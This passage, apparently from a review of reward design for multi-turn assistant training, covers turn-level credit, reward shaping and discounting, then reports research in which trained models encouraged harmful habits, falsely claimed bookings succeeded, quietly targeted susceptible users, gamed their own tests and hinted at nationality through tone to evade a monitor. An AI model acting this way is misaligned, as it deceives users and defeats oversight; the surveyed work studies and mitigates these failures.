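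If the judge scores three replies at 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, and $k$ runs only over the replies in that conversation, their rescaled rewards would be 0, 0.43 and 1 whether the conversation was rated 9 or 2. The outcome could then affect training only through the judge's opinion of each reply. If $k$ runs over the whole dataset, the rewards still depend on the rating. With a dataset minimum of 0 and maximum of 10, they would be 0.27, 0.54 and 0.9 in a conversation rated 9, and 0.06, 0.12 and 0.2 in one rated 2.

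Yu and colleagues don't specify which set of scores they use for rescaling. The index in their formula is where the turn number usually goes, which suggests a single conversation, but they describe the rescaling as "within each dimension", which could mean the whole dataset. The choice determines whether Sotopia-RL combines an outcome with a judge's opinion or mostly trains on the opinion, so anyone reusing the method should check the code first.

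### What agreement between judges shows

Yu and colleagues defend the judge's scores by pointing out that different language models largely agree on them, with correlations above 0.7. They also had four people annotate 20 conversations. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the annotators' scores at 0.64 to 0.77, and the annotators' scores correlated with each other at 0.72 to 0.93.

This shows that the scores aren't arbitrary and that a cheaper judge could probably replace GPT-4o. But the scores may still not measure credit, because all the judges read the same finished transcript and can make the same mistake about what caused the outcome. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of three independent parts: the reply's true credit, an impression that all judges share, and the judge's own error. If true credit accounts for 20% of the variance, the shared impression for 50% and individual error for 30%,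 two judges will correlate at 0.7, but each judge's correlation with true credit will be only $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$. Under this model, if two judges correlate at 0.7, each judge's correlation with true credit could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.84.

Shared impressions are quite likely here, because the reply that closes a deal is easier to notice than the question ten messages earlier that made the deal possible. Human annotators can overlook that question too, so adding them doesn't remove the problem. Easy cases may also raise the correlations, because everyone can agree that a goodbye contributed nothing.

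Yu and colleagues argue that these scores don't strictly need to agree directly with people's, as long as the trained model improves. That is reasonable for a developer who only wants a better model, but the improvement is weak evidence that the credit was right. A version trained only on the judge's scores for improving the relationship reached 7.24 on the goal, slightly above the 7.21 of the version trained on the goal itself. Rewarding generally pleasant and constructive replies might explain much of the gain.

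A replacement experiment like that of Weilnhammer and colleagues would test the judge's scores directly, and it would be easy to run in SOTOPIA because models play both characters. If the scores measure credit, replacing the replies that the judge scored high should lower the conversation's outcome most. The test should also replace early replies that the judge rated unimportant, and replies from failed conversations, where the product rule gives the least information.

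## Rewarding progress at each turn and discounting later turns

After a conversation ends, the judge in Sotopia-RL decides how much each reply contributed. Developers can also measure progress during the conversation and reward the assistant whenever the measure improves. For example, they can check how many steps of the website move are complete, or how distressed a simulated user is. They still have to choose which replies share in each reward, and whether a reward should count for less when it arrives many turns after the reply.

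### Where to place the rewards

Suppose the website move takes four replies. The second gets the files copied, which is worth 0.3, the third restores the database, worth 0.2, and the fourth gets the site working, worth 1. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, distinguish three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
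|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All rewards merged at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| A reward at every turn | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |

Merging keeps the total at 1.5 but loses information about when the assistant made progress, so GRPO would credit all four replies with 1.5. The fourth reply came after the files and the database were in place, so it can't have earned the 0.5 for them. Adding up only the rewards from each reply's turn onwards gives the four replies 1.5, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.

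Crediting a reply with rewards from earlier turns adds noise without changing the average update, as with GRPO's single score. If ten turns have independent rewards of equal variance, their total has ten times the variance of a single reward. Summing only the rewards from the current turn onwards reduces this to 5.5 times, averaged over the ten turns.

Each turn's sum has to include later rewards, because a reply can help cause them. Wei and colleagues also tried splitting each conversation into single-turn examples, each with its own reward. The model trained this way often earned high intermediate rewards but answered only 29.3% of questions correctly, compared with 44.7% when it trained on whole conversations with a reward at every turn. Splitting the conversations also hurt performance when the only reward came at the end, so ignoring later rewards explains only part of that gap.

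In the simplest experiment, a model searched Wikipedia once and then answered a question. It answered 50.1% of questions correctly after training with a reward at each turn and 33.5% with merged rewards. After training with the final reward alone, it made no successful searches and answered no questions correctly. But this version of GRPO branches at every turn, which is impractical in long conversations. With PPO, which avoids the branching, the gap was smaller: accuracy was 44.7% with turn rewards and 43.2% with a final reward.

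Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison in *ProCredit*, using AppWorld, a set of simulated phone apps in which automatic checks decide whether a task is complete. One task is to move a wake-up alarm earlier and turn off the other alarms. ProCredit reruns the checks after every turn and rewards the change in the fraction passed. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

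| Training | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, final outcome only | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| GRPO, progress merged into the final score | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| ProCredit, progress credited at each turn | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |

The two methods that used progress gave any given attempt the same total score, so most of the gain came from crediting progress at the right turn. But the gap narrowed to about two points for the largest model.

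### Rewarding the change in the user's state

Let $d_t$ measure how far the user is from a good state after reply $t$, with $d_0$ the distance before the first reply. Each reply's reward is the reduction in distance:

$$r_t = d_{t-1} - d_t, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = d_0 - d_T$$

If the distance goes from 10 to 7, then 8, then 3, the rewards are 3, −1 and 5. They add up to 7, the first distance minus the last, because each distance in between is added once and subtracted once.

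The minus signs in the formula above matter because they make losses cancel gains. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a simulated bicycle whose trainers rewarded it for moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. An assistant rewarded only for improvements in a user's mood could likewise earn reward by upsetting the user and then comforting them.

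The starting value also has to be outside the assistant's control. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model wrote a program and then revised it. When the reward was only the improvement between the two versions, the model often made its first version worse to increase the reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved when such rewards are safe to add. Let $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, be any number that depends only on the state, such as the distance with its sign reversed. The extra reward for moving from one state to the next is

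$$F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Adding $F$ to an existing reward leaves the best policies unchanged, even if the potential is a poor guide to progress. A reward for transitions that does not have this form can change the best policy, unless further assumptions hold. The proof rests on the same cancellation. Over a whole conversation, the extra rewards contribute

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

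The starting potential is the same for every policy. In tasks that end, the final potential must not depend on what the assistant did, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual solution of setting it to zero. The extra rewards then add the same constant to every policy's return, so they can speed up learning but can't change which policy is best.

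This guarantee is much less useful when the shaping term is the whole reward. The original reward is then zero, so the theorem guarantees only that all policies remain equally good. With a final potential of zero, every conversation from the same opening would get the same return, and there would be nothing to learn. Developers therefore have to keep the final value, which makes the total $d_0 - d_T$ when $\gamma = 1$. The measure of progress then becomes the goal. If it covers distress but not false beliefs, the theorem gives no protection against an assistant that comforts people by agreeing with their delusions.

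ProCredit also keeps the final value, but adds it to a score for the real outcome. A success scores 1 and progress adds at most 0.5, so any success beats any failure. Ma and colleagues show that this preserves the best policies when the task is solvable. With an unpredictable user, there may be no policy that succeeds every time, and adding progress can then change how policies rank. Suppose one reply leads to complete success 20% of the time and otherwise to no progress, for an average score of 0.30. Another reply never leads to success but always passes two of three checks, so it scores higher, at 0.33.

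### MICA: immediate progress and later progress

*MICA* applies this kind of reward to emotional support. Its environment comes from EMPA, a test in which a model talks to a simulated user who has three needs: to be understood, to be comforted and to be encouraged to act. A judge model scores how each reply changes the three needs, and the distance is

$$d_t = \sqrt{x_t^2 + y_t^2 + z_t^2}$$

where all three coordinates are zero once the needs are met. If a user starts at $(-6,-8,0)$ and a reply moves them to $(-3,-4,0)$, the distance falls from 10 to 5, and the reply earns 5.

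MICA calculates two numbers for each reply. One is the immediate reward $r_t$, and the other is the return from that turn onwards, with $\gamma = 0.95$. It holds four conversations from the same opening and puts each number on a common scale by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. For the returns, the average covers only replies at the same turn, because returns vary systematically with position in the conversation. Immediate rewards show no such trend, so MICA pools them over all the turns of all four conversations. The final credit is half of each:

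$$A_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{G_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{r_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the assistant asks a question at the fifth turn that makes no immediate progress but leads to a return of 6, while the other three conversations have returns of 4, 4 and 2 from that turn. The question's scaled return is $+1.41$. If immediate rewards average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, its scaled immediate reward is $-0.5$, and its credit is $+0.46$, less than its return alone would give it. The return already includes the immediate reward, so MICA counts immediate progress twice.

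The conversations MICA compares at the fifth turn also have different histories. A good reply to a user who is already hard to help may get a low score because the other users were easier. Once only one of the four conversations is still going, its return equals the average, which makes that half of the credit zero.

The table gives EMPA scores, averaged over three training runs. GRPO used the same progress rewards as MICA but merged them into one total per conversation.

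| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Immediate progress only | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

Qwen3-32B gained 4.7 points from merged rewards, 9.4 from immediate rewards and 15.3 from MICA. The version with immediate rewards also used a different normalisation from MICA, so the gap between the two doesn't isolate the value of looking ahead. A closer test on the two smallest models isolated it by comparing MICA with each of its halves alone. On Qwen3-8B, the immediate half scored 38.5, the later half 36.1 and the mixture 41.5. On Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 50.8, 54.5 and 58.2 respectively.

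Rewarding the distance worked much worse than rewarding the change in distance, because the distance at any turn depends mostly on what happened before that turn. With pooled normalisation, Qwen3-8B scored 18.2 when rewarded for the distance and 38.5 when rewarded for the change.

Qwen3-235B played both the user and the judge in training, and Gemini 2.5 Pro played both in the test. Replacing the training judge with either of two other models changed Qwen3-32B's score by less than a point, but the model playing the user stayed the same. The judge's scores can also be coarse. In a sample conversation about learning to parallel park, it gave 11 of the 12 replies the same score on all three needs. If that is typical, much of the difference in credit between replies comes from the shape of the distance formula rather than the judge's ratings.

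### EIBench: moving credit between turns

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) also reuses a simulated user's state, but keeps the conversation's outcome as a separate signal. After each reply, the simulator updates two numbers from 0 to 100, one for how negative the user's emotions are and one for how willing the user is to trust the assistant and keep talking. The final state determines the outcome score, which is 0 for no change from the start, 100 for a realistic good ending and −100 for a clear breakdown.

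The reward for a turn, $p_t$, is the average of the fall in negative emotion and the rise in trust, divided by 100. Training adds it to GRPO's credit for the conversation after subtracting the conversation's own average:

$$A_t = A^{\text{GRPO}} + 15\,(p_t - \bar p)$$

If three replies earn 0.10, −0.02 and 0.01, the average is 0.03, and the adjustments are $+1.05$, $-0.75$ and $-0.30$. The adjustments add up to zero, so they move credit between replies without changing the conversation's total credit.

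Centring can penalise replies that prepare for later progress. Suppose a question earns 0 and enables the next two replies to earn 0.12 and 0.06. The average is 0.06, so the question's adjustment is $-0.9$. A pointless question followed by no progress would have an adjustment of zero. GRPO's credit for the outcome has to outweigh this difference, and it will if the useful question usually leads to a much better ending.

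The adjustment helped a lot. With full training, Qwen3-8B's score on 213 held-out scenarios rose from −22.4 to +22.4. It reached only −4.9 when Zhu and colleagues removed the turn rewards, and +10.0 when they kept the rewards but didn't centre them. When a different model played the user, the fully trained version's score rose from −23.7 to +16.6, so some of its improvement was specific to the simulator it trained with.

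Zhu and colleagues had people compare 15 existing models, and their rankings agreed fairly well with the simulators' (correlations of 0.82 and 0.70). They don't report a similar comparison for the models they trained. In scenarios where the assistant has to hold a boundary under pressure from the user, all 15 existing models scored below zero, while the trained 8-billion-parameter model scored +0.2. But the score measures only emotion and trust, not whether the assistant held the boundary, so an assistant that gave in could score well unless the simulated user reacted badly.

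### Faca: credit from the next user message

*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, August 2026) introduced Faca, which treats each user message as evidence about everything the assistant did since the previous one. It needs neither a judge nor a measure of the user's state. A message counts as $+1$ if the user confirms, finishes the conversation or supplies requested information; $-1$ if the user asks for clarification, challenges a solution or changes their mind; and 0 if it is vague. The simulated user writes and labels each message in the same step, and the assistant never sees the label.

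Faca compares these labels across conversations at the same turn, as MICA does with returns, and adds half the result to GRPO's credit for the outcome. This provides a training signal when all the conversations in a group succeed or all fail, where GRPO provides none. That was the case in 39% of the groups used to train the 8-billion-parameter model and 31% of those used to train the larger model.

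The table gives success rates on nine customer-service tests, averaged over three training runs.

| Model and tests | Outcome only | Outcome plus Faca |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, all nine | 34.7% | 40.6% |
| Two telecom tests | 30.3% | 47.4% |
| Other seven | 35.9% | 38.6% |
| 14 billion parameters, all nine | 42.5% | 52.7% |
| Two telecom tests | 38.5% | 83.2% |
| Other seven | 43.7% | 44.0% |

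Nearly all of the larger model's gain came from telecom, which was not part of its reinforcement learning. In the telecom tests, users carry out steps on their own phones and report what happened, so the next message often shows whether the assistant's last instruction worked. An airline customer, by contrast, usually can't see whether the assistant changed the right booking.

Controls on the smaller model suggest that the labels did more than add variety. In a single run, the average was 39.4% with correct labels, compared with 34.7% for the outcome alone. It was 33.9% when each label was moved by one turn, 32.7% with random labels, and 15.1% with reversed labels. Both the content and the timing of the user's reaction therefore mattered.

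A user's immediate reaction is still poor evidence of a delayed failure. In the website conversation, the user might respond to the wrong database assumption with "Done, what's next?", which would earn that reply $+1$, and later object to the advice to make a backup, which would earn that reply $-1$. Faca doesn't pass later reactions back to earlier replies, so only the final outcome can correct these labels. A similar problem arises with a persistent user, who will tend to agree if the assistant gives in and challenge it again if it doesn't. Zhao and colleagues state that Faca is not the kind of shaping that Ng and colleagues proved safe. They also limit its weight, because the labels come from a simulated user's reactions and not from the verified result, so a biased simulator or a wrong label could reward the wrong behaviour. They have not yet tried Faca with real users, which would require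 a separate model to label the users' messages.

### What a discount factor does

Faca has a lookahead of one message. Methods with a longer lookahead need a discount factor, even if it is 1, which means no discounting. The next table shows how much of a reward remains after a delay.

| Discount factor | Used by | 1 turn later | 5 turns later | 19 turns later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | *Kevin* | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
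| 0.9 | IterPO | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.135 |
| 0.95 | MICA | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | Turn-PPO | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 1 | ProCredit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a harm 19 turns later counts for only 0.135 of its size, so a reply with an immediate benefit of 1 would still look worthwhile if it caused a harm of 7 that many turns later.

MICA's reward makes this worse because it discounts a plain difference instead of using Ng and colleagues' formula. Suppose flattery immediately reduces a user's distress by 10, and the distress returns in full 19 turns later. The user is back where they started, but the flattering reply's return is $10 - 0.38 \times 10$, or about 6.2, because the later loss is discounted. The plain differences cancel only when $\gamma = 1$.

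One use of discounting is to reduce noise. If each of 20 turns has a reward with independent noise of equal size, the undiscounted return has 20 times the variance of one reward, and a discount factor of 0.9 cuts this to about 5 times. When a reply affects only its immediate reward, developers can then detect the effect with about a quarter as many conversations as without discounting. When the effect comes 19 turns later, they need about 14 times as many as without discounting, because discounting shrinks the effect more than the noise. If the only reward comes at the end and all conversations are the same length, discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks the signal and the noise equally.

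Discounting also shortens conversations that are going to succeed, so the choice of discount factor determines how much of a user's time a better chance of success is worth. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) uses discounting to stop an assistant asking clarifying questions indefinitely. In the earlier example, a question doubled the success rate from 40% to 80%, so training would favor asking it at any discount factor above 0.5. But suppose an immediate answer succeeds 75% of the time, and a question that takes one more turn raises this to 80%. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the question is worth $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, which is less than 0.75, so training would discourage it. With $\gamma = 0.95$, it is worth 0.76, so training would slightly favor it.

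Discounting has the opposite effect in conversations that are going to fail. A thumbs-down worth −1 counts as only −0.35 if the assistant delays it by ten turns at $\gamma = 0.9$. The assistant could therefore gain by prolonging a hopeless conversation instead of admitting that it can't help.

Ma and colleagues provide the best direct evidence on discounting. Changing ProCredit's discount factor from 1 to 0.95 lowered its completion rate from 71.5% to 68.5% for the smallest model, from 78.2% to 68.2% for the middle one and from 78.7% to 65.1% for the largest. With discounting, the small and middle models' attempts were 9% and 20% shorter than GRPO's. The losses were mostly on medium and hard tasks, which need more steps, and Ma and colleagues call this a "length tax".

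*Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write fast programs for graphics chips by revising each one over several turns, found the opposite. Scoring each version on its own failed to reward weak early versions that led to fast ones later, while giving every turn the best version's score ignored what each had contributed. Adding up later scores with a discount factor of 0.4 worked best over eight turns. The results may differ because each version of a program has its own score, so an early turn can be rewarded immediately, whereas two thirds of the maximum score in ProCredit comes only when the whole task is complete.

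Developers who want short conversations can instead subtract a small fixed penalty for each turn, which still counts a delayed harm in full. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that such penalties can make a model stop before it has solved the problem, and that no single penalty suits problems of different lengths. It favors discounting for that reason, but it concerns the length of a model's reasoning, where a mistake can't harm a user many turns later. For an assistant whose mistakes can surface late, the fixed penalty seems better, provided it is small compared with the value of success.

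*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) protects useful questions more directly by giving each question credit for the new information it brings, up to a limit, plus an estimate of how well the conversation can go from there. A question that brings nothing new gets the average estimate for that point in the conversation, minus a small penalty for the wasted turn. The assistant can then learn to stop asking without learning to avoid questions that help later.

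No discount factor can give weight to a harm that appears after the training conversation ends. Training conversations had at most eight turns in EIBench and at most 15 for MICA's smaller models, so a harm that appeared 19 turns after a reply had zero weight.

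## How rewarding outcomes can teach an assistant to steer the user

Training that counts delayed effects in full can penalise a reply for harm that surfaces much later. It also gives the reply credit for everything else it does to the rest of the conversation, including its effect on the user who will rate it. The argument that this can teach an assistant to steer people has four premises:

1. A reply can change what the user later believes, says and does.
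2. The user often judges the outcome, or determines it by making a choice.
3. Training on that outcome rewards any reply that improves it, whether the reply helped the user or only changed the user's judgement.
4. Some replies that change the user's judgement score better than honest ones, and the assistant produces them often enough for training to reinforce them.

If all four hold, training makes steering more probable, and the assistant needs no intention to manipulate anyone.

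Replies have delayed effects to credit because they change what users say and do next. When developers train on thumbs-up buttons or satisfaction ratings, those same users also judge the outcome. A program can judge some outcomes instead, such as whether a website loads, but the other person's beliefs can affect the reward even when nobody asks for a rating. For example, IterPO's negotiators were rewarded only if their partner accepted a deal, and they learned to reveal less about their own priorities.

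Some evidence from real use suggests that people's judgements in the moment are unreliable. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude and reports that, in roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 of them, depending on the subject, the assistant's influence could severely compromise a user's own judgement. Users tended to see potentially disempowering exchanges favourably at the time, though they sometimes rated them poorly afterwards.

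The third premise follows from the definition of credit. Let $J$ be the user's rating and $U$ how good the outcome really was for them, on the same scale. The credit that training gives reply $a$ over reply $a'$ is then

$$C_J(a,a') = C_U(a,a') + \Big(\mathbb{E}[J-U \mid s,a] - \mathbb{E}[J-U \mid s,a']\Big)$$

As with a simulated user's errors, overrating distorts credit only if it differs between the two replies. Suppose the assistant can either admit that it hasn't checked a backup or assure the user that the backup is fine. After the admission, 80% of users end up with a working backup and 70% give a thumbs-up. After the assurance, 60% have a working backup, but 85% give a thumbs-up. The assurance has a true credit of $-0.20$ and a measured credit of $+0.15$.

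### Teaching and manipulation

Changing the user's beliefs is not wrong in itself. An assistant that explains why backups matter may get a better rating because the user now understands the advice, and training should reward the explanation.

One way to separate teaching from deception is to check whether the listener ends up closer to the truth. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, call their measure belief misalignment. Let $\phi$ list the true facts as zeros and ones, and let $b_0$ and $b_n$ be the probabilities that the listener gives those facts before and after $n$ replies. The measure is

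$$M = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\Big)$$

where the double bars add up the absolute differences. Suppose a house has no garage and the buyer starts at 50%. An honest seller lowers that to 10%, so $M$ is $-0.4$ after one reply. A dishonest one raises it to 90%, and $M$ is $+0.4$. A measure of how far the belief moved would give 0.4 in both cases.

Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 simulated dialogues were. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment, 0.74 with the size of the belief change, and 0.67 with a count of deceptive statements. But because belief misalignment is a sum over all the facts, true statements about a house's garden and kitchen can offset a lie about its roof. It also requires a list of true facts, which may not exist when someone asks whether to leave their job.

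An assistant can also manipulate people without saying anything false, for instance by making them feel guilty or rushed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) therefore measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much people's beliefs and behaviour change, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in three countries. The distinction is useful for training too, because an outcome score records only whether an attempt succeeded, and both manipulative tactics and honest arguments can succeed or fail.

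### Models trained on users' approval

The best-known early test of whether steering the user increases reward is by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama 3 8B, which had already been through safety training, talk to simulated users. After each round, they used KTO to train the model on the conversations that got especially positive or negative feedback, then used the new model in the next round.

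| Setting | Simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants approval for a harmful habit, such as drug use | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To omit the risks and encourage it |
| Politics | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

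The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also varied the share of users who would reward encouragement. Even when only 2% of users would, the model learned to recognise them from their described traits and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. This still happened when the description didn't call those users gullible.

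Such targeting is hard to notice. A random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none from the susceptible 2%. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

The safeguards only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, this filter stopped the model from lying about bookings but led it to discourage users from travelling, for example by bringing up the weather. This discouragement is harder to catch because a remark about the weather can be good advice.

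Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, some of them unrealistic. In the advice setting, users who took the harmful action always had a good experience and then rated the assistant more highly. The conversations also had only one or two turns. Exploratory runs with up to ten steps did not produce significantly more harm, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. So the experiments support the claim that users' approval can reward manipulation, but they provide almost no evidence that crediting long-run effects makes manipulation worse.

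The follow-up *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* shows that the result depends on the model and the setting. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted the therapy, advice and politics settings and trained 11 models with GRPO, with half of the users susceptible. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated susceptible users than others. Larger models exploited susceptible users less in therapy (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size) but more in advice (+0.81) and politics (+0.72).

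Two differences between therapy and advice seem to explain much of the reversal. The therapy prompt described the model as a therapist and the user as vulnerable, and larger models responded to those cues with more caution. In the advice setting, the model had to infer from the user's writing style that they wanted validation, and larger models were better at detecting and exploiting that desire.

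Safety training also mattered. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as exploitative in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models, while their safety-trained versions showed little or no exploitation. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that GRPO preserves this protection because it compares a few replies to the same prompt, so it can't reinforce a harmful reply that the model never writes. In the earlier experiments, KTO used the extremes from a large pool of conversations, so it was more likely to find a rare harmful reply that users liked.

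The fourth premise is therefore true of some assistants and not others. The models could earn reward by exploiting the simulated users, but they could also earn it honestly. In therapy and advice, for example, replies that asked the user a question earned more reward. However, the models had at most 14 billion parameters, and those that started out harmless did not always stay that way. One 4-billion-parameter model treated both groups of users alike for the first half of training, then became more exploitative than the smallest models.

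### Engagement as the outcome

An outcome can also be a poor choice of reward even if the assistant never misleads anyone. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tried to make the companion chatbots on the Chai app more engaging. They labelled the last $K$ replies before a user left as bad and the earlier ones as good, then trained a reward model to predict these labels. At each turn, the chatbot, which got no further training, wrote four candidate replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

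In the website conversation, this simple credit assignment rule with $K = 2$ would count the wrong database assumption as a good reply and the advice to make a backup as a bad one. It would also count a reply that completely solves a user's problem as bad, because the user has no reason to continue.

The method worked by its own standard, lengthening conversations by up to 70% in live tests. One 30-day test compared three reward models with no reward model.

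| What the reward model predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in users who return on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations most did least to bring people back, so which replies counted as good depended on the measure of engagement. Irvine and colleagues treated longer conversations as a sign that people enjoyed them, and did not measure whether users were better off. *The Siren Song of LLMs* by Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) classes steering people towards prolonged, repeated or unintended interaction as a form of manipulation. If a label is based on whether the user continues the conversation, it rewards outputs that do this just as it rewards an interesting story.

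### Rating replies after their consequences

One remedy is to ask for the rating later. In ordinary RLHF, a user who rates a shopping assistant has to guess whether the product will be good, and the assistant's claims influence that guess. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a language model simulates the user's decision and its consequences before anyone gives a rating. This resembles showing raters simulated future turns, but the simulation continues past the conversation to the purchase and its result.

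The simulator may be wrong about the result. Liang and colleagues argue that this gives the assistant no reason to exaggerate, because the simulator predicts the result without reading what the assistant said. Exaggeration therefore can't directly change the prediction, but a reply can still get a better rating by steering the user towards a choice whose result the simulator overrates. If the simulator is too optimistic about cheap televisions, training will favour replies that persuade people to buy them.

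In a test of the method, 200 people each had a requirement, such as an 8K screen, and asked a chatbot about three products whose features they couldn't see. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

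| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to keep or return the product | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. This is the strongest evidence here that real people can misjudge an outcome the assistant has described to them. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings had learned to falsely claim that products met requirements, although its training feedback came from another language model.

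The task suits the method unusually well because it involves one decision whose result is easy to check. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that develop over many stages. Someone who has come to depend on an assistant over several months might also rate it highly in hindsight.

### Penalising false beliefs

Another remedy is to keep the conversation-level reward and add a term for something it omits, such as the accuracy of the user's beliefs. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a model to play a seller who tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. After each conversation, the reward combined the seller's success with a penalty for how far the buyer's beliefs had moved from the truth. Another language model played the buyer and reported those beliefs.

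| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before instruction training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-trained version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Larger Llama 3 70B, prompted to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| PPO with the deception penalty | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO lowered misalignment by 77.6% compared with the standard instruction-trained version. Abdulhai and colleagues report no significant sacrifice in task performance, but the average task reward fell by about a quarter. Some loss makes sense if the seller had been getting viewings by misdescribing the house. Imitating filtered conversations roughly halved misalignment with almost no loss of task reward, so it may be the better choice where a little deception is tolerable.

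A reward at the end of a conversation can therefore make an assistant more honest, which suggests that long horizons alone don't teach assistants to mislead users. But this reward depended on a complete list of facts about the house and a simulated buyer whose beliefs the developers could query. A seller could still gain by misleading real users about anything missing from the list.

### Approving replies without seeing the outcome

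MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, changes how far credit travels. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, have an overseer judge how useful each action will probably be later, and then train the model on that action's reward alone. Ordinary training maximises the expected return from turn $t$ onwards, but MONA maximises only

$$r^I_t + r^A_t$$

where $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is the overseer's approval. In a conversation, this amounts to training on turn-level labels from a rater who thinks ahead, with a discount factor of zero. A clarifying question gets credit if the overseer expects it to help. A reply that makes the user easier to please five turns later gets none for doing so, because the later ratings don't count towards it.

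Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA, the model has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action. It still has an incentive to influence the approval of the current action.

In the clearest experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned reward for passing its own tests. An evaluator scored the tests for correctness but not thoroughness. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that a bad program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better, even though both versions received the same rewards at each step.

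In another task, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them using only its summaries. The applicant's nationality predicted the rewarded decision, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, but training with MONA did not.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used the result as the approval. The trained model again learned to convey nationality through tone. This is a serious problem for combining MONA with most methods in this field, since REFUEL, CollabLLM and IterPO all base a reply's credit on simulated or recorded outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues make the same objection to RLHS, and they prefer forecasts to hindsight for future systems with superhuman abilities.

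The drawback is that the model learns only strategies whose value the overseer can recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. In the website conversation, an overseer who doesn't know that database versions matter would approve the confident instructions, and the label would stay wrong even if the instructions later failed. In January 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of that time because developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking. None of their experiments involved conversations with users.

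### Errors at short and long horizons

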